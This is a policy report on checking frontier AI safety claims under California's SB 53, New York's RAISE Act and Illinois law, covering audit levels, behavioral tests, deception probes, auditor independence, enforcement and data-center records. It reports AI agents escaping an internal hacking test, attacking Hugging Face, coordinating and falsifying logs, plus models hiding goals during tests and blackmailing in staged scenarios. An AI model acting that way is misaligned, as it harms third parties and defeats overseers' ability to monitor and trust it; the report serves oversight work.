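Similarly, New York's original RAISE Act would have made large developers hire auditors to verify their compliance and send annual reports to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reports concerns about the audits' cost and effectiveness.

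The law firm Akerman describes the debate over these audits in Illinois. The Computer and Communications Industry Association objected that the state had no standards, infrastructure or qualified evaluators for the audits it was about to require. It wanted Illinois to study first whether independent verification was feasible, as Virginia and Connecticut had told their state agencies to do. TechNet, a group of technology executives, complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". The Chamber of Progress warned that companies would have to expose sensitive systems to untested auditors.

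Supporters replied that an auditing industry was already developing. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, said the industry included large international accounting firms. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The main argument for requiring audits before the industry is ready is that firms have little reason to train auditors until somebody has to hire them.

Auditor capacity seems to be a smaller problem than the lack of standards. Akerman estimates that the law covers perhaps a dozen companies, so Illinois needs about a dozen audits a year. Without standards, however, two competent auditors could examine the same company and reach different conclusions, and readers would have no way to tell which was right. But legislators in California and New York could have appointed a body to write the standards instead of dropping the audit.

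### Four levels of assurance

The most detailed proposal for such standards comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers would know how much an auditor had seen and how far to trust the conclusion.

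| Level | Time and estimated cost | Access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | No evidence in three weeks of testing that the model can reliably help with new cyberattacks | Abilities that take great skill to draw out; anything the company conceals |
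| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to the model's internal workings; samples of logs; records of decisions and computing power; staff interviews | The company's own tests can be reproduced, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | The company has had no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
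| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams; checks on the computer chips; unannounced inspections | The company is complying with agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

At the lowest level, the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust. At the second, the auditor relies mainly on evidence they gather directly, which can expose careless testing or a company that published only its best results. Neither level is likely to catch fraud. The fourth level would be strict enough to verify a treaty between rival countries.

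Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they wrote that auditors could already work at the first level and might manage the second by mid-2026. They thought the third might be feasible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, but only with large investments. The cost estimates are very uncertain, but a $1 million audit would equal only 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million.

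The Illinois audit does not exactly match any of the levels. Auditors review internal controls and unredacted documents, which resembles part of the second level, but the law does not clearly give them even the access to models that the first level requires. It also does not require them to state how confident they are.

#### Why a whole company is harder to audit than a model

An auditor who assesses one model correctly can still be wrong about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues give several examples. A company may have a well-protected public model and a riskier internal version with access to more tools. It may protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, so a thief could run the model without any of its safeguards. Two components that are safe separately can also be dangerous when combined.

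An audit can also go out of date quickly. A company may change a filter or connect a model to a new tool the week after the auditor leaves, and an annual report would then describe a system that no longer exists. Brundage and colleagues propose that each conclusion state the model version and settings it depends on, and lapse when these change materially. They also propose yearly reviews of slow-changing matters such as management, separate reviews triggered by major releases and incidents, and software to monitor fast changes. Illinois requires only the yearly audit.

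Many of Brundage's co-authors work for organizations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and a law based on the proposal would probably bring those organizations more work. That is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing the proposal recommends. It is less reason to doubt the proposal's account of what each level of auditing cannot detect, because auditors have little to gain by admitting those limits.

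### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants already use two levels of assurance, which companies could apply to parts of an AI report. Under limited assurance, the auditor mainly asks questions and looks for implausible figures, then says whether they found anything to suggest that the report is materially wrong. Under reasonable assurance, the auditor tests controls and traces figures back to their sources before stating that the report is accurate in all material respects, though this is still not a guarantee.

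Auditors provide reasonable assurance on a US-listed company's annual accounts and a lighter review, similar to limited assurance, of its quarterly accounts. The European Union requires limited assurance for corporate sustainability statements and has abandoned a plan to require reasonable assurance.

For example, Larkmoor AI, the fictional developer in the earlier sample entries, reports that its monitors caught 352 of 400 staged attempts at sabotage. For limited assurance, an auditor might interview the team, check the arithmetic and ask why the rate has changed since last year. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also sample some of the 400 attempts, read their logs and check whether each one triggered an alert. These extra checks could reveal invented results that a limited assurance review might miss.

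Unlike AI auditors, accountants also have long experience of deciding how large an error must be to matter. Brundage and colleagues note that nobody has agreed on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new audit. Until people agree on such thresholds, the meaning of "accurate in all material respects" will be less definite in a safety report than in financial accounts.

### Can tests of behavior show that a model is safe?

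Auditors at every level would rely partly on testing how models behave. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that such tests cannot support some of the most important claims. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Laws and other official rules increasingly ask for evidence that dangerous properties are absent, such as hidden goals or a tendency to escape human control.
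2. A behavioral test records only what a model does during the test.
3. A model that hides a dangerous goal during testing can produce the same record as a model that has no such goal.
4. The record therefore cannot show which of the two models the auditor has tested.

Behavioral tests can establish some claims. If a model writes a working cyberattack in a test, the auditor knows that it can. Seth and Sankarapu also accept behavioral tests as sufficient for narrow questions about bias or about how well a model copes with specified disruptions. They object to treating a clean test result as proof that a model has no hidden goal.

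One paper that inventories 21 laws and other instruments calls a claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence does not logically support the conclusion. It defines an "audit gap" as the difference between the access that a law's evidence seems to assume and the access that independent evaluators routinely get. California's SB 53 falls into the paper's worst category because evaluators do not routinely have the access that the law's claims about catastrophic capabilities assume. The paper suggests that better access could close the gap for the duties on risky models in the EU's AI Act.

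#### How strong is the argument?

The third step is crucial, and its strength depends on how well models can conceal hidden goals. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that a model without one always passes the tests. The table shows what probability the auditor should assign to a hidden goal after the model passes.

| Share of models with hidden goals that the tests would expose | Suspicion after a clean result |
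|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 40% | About 3% |
| 95% | About 0.3% |

Seth and Sankarapu's argument applies to the first row, where the tests are useless. If models sometimes show unsafe behavior during tests, the tests do provide evidence, although never proof. Seth and Sankarapu note that tests have caught leading models blackmailing people in staged scenarios. But those models could also sometimes distinguish a test from real use, and nobody knows which row applies to the next generation of models. The title's claim that testing "cannot verify" safety is therefore right, but testing can still give an auditor some evidence.

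It can be hard for an auditor to establish that a model is safe, even if it behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. If testers try 300 times to obtain dangerous instructions and the model refuses every time, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, about 10,000 out of a million similar attempts by real users might succeed. This calculation assumes that real users ask in the same ways as the testers.

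The first step is less secure. SB 53 requires a company to summarize its own risk assessments, but does not require it to prove that a model has no hidden goals. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that satisfying a law is different from verifying the claim behind it. The larger problem is that readers may take a lawful report as verification. Their inventory of 21 instruments also depends partly on judgment, and they checked only four against the original legal texts.

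#### Looking inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence from a model's internal workings. A linear probe is a simple statistical tool for finding a pattern in the model's internal activity, such as one that appears when the model deceives someone. In activation patching, researchers change part of that activity and see whether the model's behavior changes too. They can also compare the model before and after safety training to check whether the training produced the pattern.

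In one experiment, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But deception may be rare in ordinary use, in which case most flagged responses would be honest. If 100 of a million responses were deceptive, the probes would catch 95 to 99 of them and also flag about 10,000 honest ones. An auditor would need another way to tell which flagged responses were deceptive.

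One proposal is a voluntary trial in which an outside evaluator would repeat all three kinds of test in a secure computing environment, to keep the company's model from leaking. An independent body would set minimum scores in advance, and the evaluator would publish the results even if they fell below those minimums. The trial would be feasible for probes and some patching on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the full set of tests on the largest models.

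The strongest objection is that this could replace one kind of weak evidence with another. A probe might find a pattern that accompanies deception in the experiment but not elsewhere, or a company might train its model to produce a reassuring pattern. To guard against this, Seth and Sankarapu would require agreement among three kinds of evidence. If the trial failed, they would have governments demand less ambitious safety claims.

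### What records and interviews add

An auditor can supplement tests with company documents and interviews. Documents can show what managers knew when they approved a release. They might show, for example, that the safety team warned that a test was too easy and that the published report omitted the warning, which rerunning the test would not reveal. Interviews can show where practice differs from written policy. A policy might give the safety team a week to review each model, while staff say they usually get an afternoon.

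Logs of ordinary use are especially useful for detecting a model that behaves well only in tests, because they record its behavior when there were fewer signs of a test. But a company may not keep every log, and a model may detect that someone is reading them. Records of computing power can help reveal a training run or an internal model that the company did not disclose.

An auditor with access to unpublished material can also judge whether redactions are reasonable, which ordinary readers cannot do. According to Brundage and colleagues, METR has reviewed an unredacted company document and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. Auditors could do this for every report without revealing the redacted information.

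This evidence is strongest on compliance and can considerably help an auditor assess the measurements, but the auditor must still judge safety. If documents, interviews, logs and internal tests are all consistent, a hidden problem is less likely, but a company that controls the records could mislead an auditor through several of these sources at once. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason.

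### When the company pays its own auditor

In Illinois, the company chooses and pays its auditor. The law bans payments that depend on the result, but this removes only the most direct conflict of interest. A company can still replace a critical auditor with a more lenient one, so an auditor who expects to compete for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. AI evaluators face further pressure because a company can deny them access to its next model.

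Auditor independence rules from other industries are difficult to copy. Brundage and colleagues note that these rules typically treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven equal clients to keep each below 15%. If Illinois covers a dozen companies and each hires one auditor, at most one such firm could meet that limit. Large accounting firms could meet it easily, but they would have to hire or subcontract much of the technical expertise. Many available experts also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other specialists take part if they disclose theirs.

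The EU's Digital Services Act offers a partial precedent. It requires the largest online platforms to pay for yearly independent audits of how they handle illegal content and other risks, and the auditors must provide reasonable assurance. As in Illinois, the fee cannot depend on the result. The EU goes further by barring auditors from selling related services to the platform for a year before and after the audit, and from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Platforms must also publish a response to the auditor's recommendations, which Illinois does not require of AI companies.

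The first round of these audits was published in late 2024. The auditors, most of them from large accounting firms, reported that several platforms had failed to meet some of their duties, which shows that auditors can criticize a platform that pays them. Readers cannot tell from the reports how many failures the auditors missed or treated too gently.

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide better evidence. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck a sample of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit than auditors whom the factories chose and paid. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it does not show how much random assignment alone would achieve.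 Chimney smoke is also much easier to measure than an AI model's dangers.

Brundage and colleagues discuss several similar remedies for AI, including a levy on the industry, a fund run by a regulator, and payment by insurers, who would lose money if an auditor missed a serious risk. They do not choose one, because evidence on them is scarce. They also want a body to inspect auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board can do for the auditors of US-listed companies. Illinois could make a useful start before 2028 by assigning auditors from an approved list and collecting their fees from the companies. This would require an amendment, since the current law has the developer choose and pay the auditor.

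## How can regulators and residents check a report, and what follows if it is false?

A company can choose its auditor but not its regulator, and some regulators can force it to hand over evidence. But most evidence about AI safety comes from inside the company, so officials often have to learn of a problem before they know what to ask for. Residents have less legal power, but they can check many local claims against records the company doesn't control.

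### What regulators can see about safety

California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports from companies and the public, as well as companies' summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. According to Counsel Stack, its short incident form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. A report can alert officials to a problem, but they would need the company's logs to find out whether its account is complete.

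This system produced no report in its first major test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had set up, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Agents also falsified parts of their activity logs. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

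That conclusion is debatable. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. Falsified logs look like deception, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking. But the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law gives no method for deciding this. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

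The state learned more by investigating. Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on November 16, and the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

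A subpoena may also be the state's only way to read the unredacted originals of published documents. SB 53 makes companies keep these originals for five years but does not require them to send copies to anyone. But a company can resist a subpoena. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

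OpenAI gave two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, access to study the attack. But it limited them to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. Investigators with legal powers would not have to accept those limits.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell officials what a company has left out of its reports. SB 53 protects staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees, according to Latham & Watkins.

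The protection has several gaps. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the protection does not cover outside evaluators, who may know more about a model's dangers than most of the company's staff. Legislators also removed coverage of contractors from the bill. Someone who reports a danger has to connect it to a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. An engineer's concern that a model could kill ten people would fall below that threshold, although the engineer could still report a violation of the law.

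Illinois' approach is somewhat broader. According to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*, its law amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to ban retaliation against people who disclose violations in good faith, and requires notices of employees' rights.

Whistleblowers are especially useful for checking claims about what managers knew. A test log might show that a model passed, while an employee could explain that the team had tried an easier test after the model failed a harder one. The attorney general could then subpoena the records of the failed test instead of asking for everything.

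### Which offices have the powers, and who works in them

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, and only the attorney general can seek fines. The emergency office mainly prepares for disasters, and it explains the AI law on the web page of its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Cybersecurity staff could understand a report on stolen model weights, but they would probably need outside help to judge whether a company had properly tested a model for hidden goals. SB 53 gives the emergency office no power to test models itself.

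In New York, the new office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department will have broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It has long experience examining companies that are reluctant to disclose problems, but much less experience evaluating AI models. The attorney general can also sue large developers.

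New York has a funding advantage. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that large developers must pay a share of the department's costs. If the office spent $6 million a year and divided the cost equally among 12 companies, each would pay $500,000, or 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. The office could therefore pay for specialists without taxpayer money, though it would still have to compete with AI companies' salaries.

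Illinois's emergency management agency administers the law in consultation with the attorney general. Only the attorney general can enforce it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois officials will have audit reports, so they will not have to start every inquiry from the company's own summary.

The European Commission has much stronger powers. If a developer's documents are not enough, the Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A company that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine. The Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only some of them work on the most capable models. With few technical staff, the office would have to choose which claims to test.

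### The ban on false statements

SB 53, as reproduced by Public.Law, bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban is limited to the reports the law requires, so a false claim in a blog post or an interview could also break the law.

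Neither ban applies to a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. The company needs to satisfy both conditions. Suppose Larkmoor AI, the invented developer in the earlier examples, reports that its monitors caught 352 of 400 staged attacks when they really caught 325:

- If a careful employee copied the figure from a database with a hidden fault, the exception would probably protect the company.
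- If the safety team had warned managers that the figure was wrong, the company would have trouble showing good faith.
- If managers believed the figure but nobody had checked it, the statement might be honest and still unreasonable.

The attorney general would also have to show that the error was material. Catching 325 attacks means a success rate of about 81% instead of 88%, which could matter to someone deciding whether to rely on the monitors, while an error of one attack probably would not.

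This exception for honest mistakes covers only false or misleading statements. SB 53 separately requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and that duty has no equivalent exception. A company could therefore break its framework without having lied about it, which matters when the company and its critics disagree over what the framework requires.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

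OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but gave it that rating as a precaution.

Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group argued that a "high" cybersecurity rating required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had apparently released the model without them.

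OpenAI replied that the framework requires those safeguards only if a model also has long-range autonomy, meaning it can work independently for long periods. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and explained its reading in the safety report published with the model. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had completed the full testing process and had not shown long-range autonomy, a judgment its internal Safety Advisory Group confirmed. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

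Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, thought the framework was clear and did not support OpenAI's reading. The Midas Project also questioned the finding on autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already ranked first in public tests of independent work. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

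The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The question apparently remains unsettled, because the state's November lawsuit focuses on attacks by OpenAI's agents during testing.

Outsiders could compare the framework with the safety report, but they could not see how OpenAI's staff had understood the disputed sentence before the release. An investigator could look for earlier emails, drafts and meeting notes. If these documents showed that staff had always read the sentence OpenAI's way, the company's public statements would probably qualify for the good-faith exception. If staff had planned for the safeguards and managers adopted the narrower reading when the safeguards looked likely to delay the release, OpenAI's position would be much weaker.

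The autonomy finding would be harder to check. An investigator could confirm that OpenAI ran its substitute tests and got the reported results, but specialists might still disagree about whether those tests measured autonomy. OpenAI could have avoided much of the argument by amending the sentence before the release, which SB 53 would have allowed if it published the new wording with a justification within 30 days.

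A similar dispute arose in July. Fortune (2026) reports that Calvin and the Midas Project thought the models that attacked Hugging Face had reached the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's framework, at which OpenAI must put safeguards in place before it continues development.

### How large are the penalties?

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny. New York and Illinois have the same maximum for a first violation but allow up to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* and Latham & Watkins. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

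| Maximum fine | Company with $500 million in revenue | Company with $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| State, first violation: $1 million | 0.2% of revenue | 0.002% of revenue |
| New York or Illinois, later violation: $3 million | 0.6% of revenue | 0.006% of revenue |
| EU, at 3% | $15 million | $1.5 billion |

For the smaller company, the fixed €15 million limit would be slightly higher than 3% whenever a euro is worth more than a dollar.

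The state fines are too small to deter a leading developer by themselves. Suppose a company with $50 billion in revenue would lose $100 million by delaying a release for a month to finish its safety tests. Even if it were certain to be fined $1 million for skipping the tests, it would be $99 million better off. A 10% chance of the maximum EU fine would have an expected cost of $150 million, so waiting would be cheaper. The Commission rarely has to impose the maximum, though, and a company may expect a much smaller fine.

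The penalty could be larger if a company omitted several safeguards from one release, since a court might count three omissions as one violation or three. Even 20 violations would cost the company at most $20 million in California, a fifth of what the delay would have cost.

#### Using older laws

General consumer law may lead to larger penalties. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The state accuses the company of misleading the public about how securely it tested its models, and wants penalties and a court order to stop the dangerous conduct. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

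The Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court treated a misleading statement to each of 100,000 customers as a separate violation, the maximum would be $250 million. The law also covers business practices that break other laws, so the state could use it against conduct that violates SB 53. But a court order could matter more than the penalties. If a court made OpenAI stop testing its strongest models until it could contain them, the delay might cost the company billions.

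In November, four nonprofits used the same law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They cite incidents in which AI agents entered an Australian health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Private plaintiffs under this law must normally show that they themselves lost money or property, which could be difficult for groups that mainly want safer AI.

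### Independent records of local effects

Residents can check many claims about a data center without anything from inside the company. The table lists the main records and their limits.

| Record | What it can check | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Utility meters and bills | Electricity and water that the site buys | Electricity it generates and water from its own wells |
| Water withdrawal permits and reports | Water from wells, rivers and lakes | Withdrawals too small to need a permit or report |
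| Air permits | Number and type of engines, their fuel and their emission limits | Engines without a permit, and how often each one runs |
| Tax-abatement contracts | The tax break, and the jobs and investment the company promised | Whether the company would have come without the tax break |
| Satellite, aerial and thermal images | Buildings, turbines and which machines are hot | What happens when nobody is taking pictures |

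A city-owned utility usually has to answer public records requests, but it may be able to withhold a customer's data. Privately owned utilities generally do not have to answer such requests. Many local governments must report the revenue they give up through tax abatements, but often only as a total for each program, so residents may still need the contract to learn what one data center receives.

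The records are most useful together. Suppose a company reports that it used 300 million litres of water, and the town billed it for the same amount. A state register might show that the company also pumped 100 million litres from its own well, which would mean it reported a quarter less than it actually used.

### The turbines in Memphis

The dispute over xAI's first data center in Memphis shows how residents can combine such records. The company announced the site in June 2024 and soon installed gas turbines, which can start supplying electricity sooner than a new utility connection can. Most of the following dates come from the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The center represents groups that oppose the turbines, so its legal conclusions deserve more caution than its photographs.

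The check took five steps:

1. Residents saw turbines at the site and told the center about them.
2. On August 1, 2024, the center asked the county health department for any permits. The department found none.
3. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines.
4. On April 9, the center photographed the site from the air and counted 35. The mayor, Paul Young, then said that only 15 of them were running.
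5. On April 24, the center took thermal images, which showed that more than 30 were operating.

The ordinary photographs could not have disproved the mayor's statement, because a turbine looks much the same whether it is on or off. The thermal images provided the missing evidence by showing heat, but they covered too short a time to show whether 30 turbines ran every day. They also could not measure pollution.

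Estimating the pollution took further assumptions. Inside Climate News' *In South Memphis, Elon Musk’s Colossus Operated Gas Turbines Without Appropriate Permits* cites the center's estimate that the turbines could emit more than 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Their actual emissions depended on how long and how hard they ran. The center also cites a study of NASA data that found a 3% rise in nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived. Satellite measurements cannot easily separate the turbines' share of the gas from the effects of changes in traffic, weather and other industry.

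#### What the evidence changed

Within 15 days of the first aerial photographs, outsiders had strong evidence against the claim that only 15 turbines were running. Changing what happened at the site took much longer. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that county officials argued the turbines did not need permits, despite a longstanding policy of the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). On June 17, the center threatened to sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, and xAI then removed the turbines that its application did not cover.

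On July 2, the county approved the remaining 15 turbines. E&E News' *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* reports that opponents had wanted the county to shut xAI down and fine it for operating without permits. An appeals board dismissed their challenge as moot in December. In January 2026, the EPA stated in a revised rule that even temporary turbines need permits, which supported the opponents' view of the law.

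By then, a similar dispute had started across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI was running turbines to power its second Memphis data center. Neighbors' noise complaints in November 2025 were the first public sign that the turbines were running. Journalists from Floodlight later recorded them with a thermal camera on a drone. In April 2026, the NAACP sued xAI, alleging that it had run 27 turbines there without an air permit, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*. Mississippi had approved xAI's planned power plant at the site a month earlier.

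xAI had no duty to tell residents how many turbines it was running in Memphis. The disputed number came from the mayor, so there was no company report to prove false. A site report listing the number of turbines, their running hours and their permit numbers would have informed residents without anyone having to fly over the site, and would have made xAI responsible for the figures.

### What follows from a false local report

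The penalty depends on which law the company broke. Under the federal Clean Air Act, the maximum civil penalty is more than $120,000 per day for each violation. A 100-day violation could therefore cost more than $12 million, far above the maximum state fine for a first false statement about AI safety. It is also a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement in a document that the act requires.

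The Clean Air Act lets residents sue a polluter without waiting for a regulator if they give 60 days' notice first. The NAACP gave this notice in both disputes. The notice alone may be enough, as it apparently was in Memphis. The new laws in New York and Illinois give residents no equivalent right to sue over a false AI safety report.

Tax-abatement contracts can also have strong remedies. If a company promised 50 permanent jobs and created only 30, the local government could reclaim part of the tax break, but only if it had negotiated that right. The newer reporting laws can be weaker. Nebraska's annual reporting requirement, for example, has no penalty of its own, so a company might pay nothing for reporting a false water figure.

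### Why a water figure is easier to verify than a safety claim

A utility charges for water by volume, so it has its own reason to measure correctly. If the utility and the company report different amounts, an engineer can test the meter. Nobody has a comparable way to measure the chance that a model will escape control.

A data center's neighbors can also observe some of its effects directly. A running turbine gives off heat whether or not the company reports it, and people outside the fence can measure the noise. Safety tests, however, happen on the company's computers, so outsiders may not know that they took place, and the company can choose which ones to publish.

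Outsiders do have evidence when an AI incident affects someone outside the company. According to California's complaint, OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack when Hugging Face told it, days afterwards. Investigators also got a separate record of what the agents had done from Hugging Face's own systems. A victim's logs can therefore help check an incident report, much as a water bill helps check a site report. But this works only after an attack has reached someone who notices it. If a model nearly escapes and leaves no trace outside the company, outsiders have no independent evidence of what happened.

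#### Local claims that are hard to check

Some local claims are much harder to verify than a water total. An auditor can count the employees on a company's payroll and ask contractors for their records. But claims about jobs "supported" elsewhere in town usually depend on a model of how spending spreads through the local economy. If a data center employs 50 people and the model assumes that each job supports four others, the company can claim 250 jobs. If each job really supports only one other, the total is 100. Payroll records can confirm only the 50 direct jobs, and residents have no list of names to check the rest.

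Nobody can observe how many people the area would have employed without the data center. A builder who works on the site might otherwise have worked on a hospital. A sound estimate would compare the area with similar areas that had no new data center, but two reasonable analysts could choose different areas and get different answers.

Effects on electricity bills raise the same problem. Suppose a utility builds a $200 million power line for a data center, but would have needed the line in five years anyway because the area is growing. An opponent might attribute the full $200 million to the data center. The company could answer that it only moved the spending forward. At a financing cost of 7% a year, building the line five years early adds about $57 million in today's money:

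$200 million − ($200 million ÷ 1.07⁵) ≈ $57 million

A regulator can confirm the $200 million from the invoice for the line, but no record can prove when the utility would have built the line without the data center. If the growth never came, the opponent's figure would be closer to the truth. The regulator can ask for the forecast the utility made before the data center applied, which is better evidence than one made after the utility had a new customer to defend.

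## Does mandatory disclosure change what companies do?

In several industries, pollution or injuries fell by roughly 8% to 14% after governments required disclosure. Other disclosure rules seem to have changed very little. Nobody has yet measured the effect of the three state AI safety laws, because even the oldest, California's, has been in force for only 11 months.

The best studies compare companies that had to disclose with similar companies that did not, before and after a rule began. Suppose injuries fall by 20% at mines under a new rule and by 8% at other mines. Better equipment might explain the 8%, so researchers credit the rule with the other 12 percentage points. This works only if injuries would have fallen at the same rate in both groups without the rule. The AI safety laws will be hard to study this way because all three states' laws cover largely the same companies, leaving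 few similar developers for comparison. Data center rules differ much more from state to state.

### Safety records at American mines

A disaster at West Virginia's Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 workers in April 2010. Congress then required mine owners that file reports with the SEC to include their safety citations in those reports and to announce any imminent-danger order within four business days. The federal mine safety agency had published the same records on its website since 2000, so the rule gave the public no new facts.

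*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared the mines of 151 companies affected by the disclosure mandate with mines whose owners did not report to the SEC. Relative to the other mines, citations per inspection hour at the affected companies' mines fell by 11% and injuries by 13%. Their coal miners also produced slightly less per hour, which raised labor costs by about 0.9% of revenue. These figures come from the 2016 working paper, which a journal published in revised form in 2017.

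The two groups had followed similar trends over the previous decade. They had also responded similarly to a 2006 safety law that applied to every mine, so public anger about the disaster probably does not explain the difference. Mines report their own injuries, so some owners may have started to hide them, but government inspectors write the citations.

Investors seem to have been part of the reason disclosure changed what companies did. A company's shares fell by an average of 0.41% when it announced an imminent danger order, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that promise socially responsible investment. The researchers call SEC filings "effectively the billboards of the financial community" in Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*. An AI company could easily copy the main findings of its model cards into its annual report, but none of the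 50 companies in Partnership on AI's review had done so.

### Fracking and nearby streams

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, forces fluid into deep rock to release oil and gas, and brings up large amounts of salty, toxic wastewater. From about 2010, many US states made companies disclose each new well's location, its operator and the chemicals in its fluid. *Internalizing Externalities* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2025) tested whether nearby rivers and streams then became cleaner. The study combined data on 154,324 wells in 16 states with 325,351 water measurements from 2006 to 2019, and compared watersheds with fracking to nearby ones without it.

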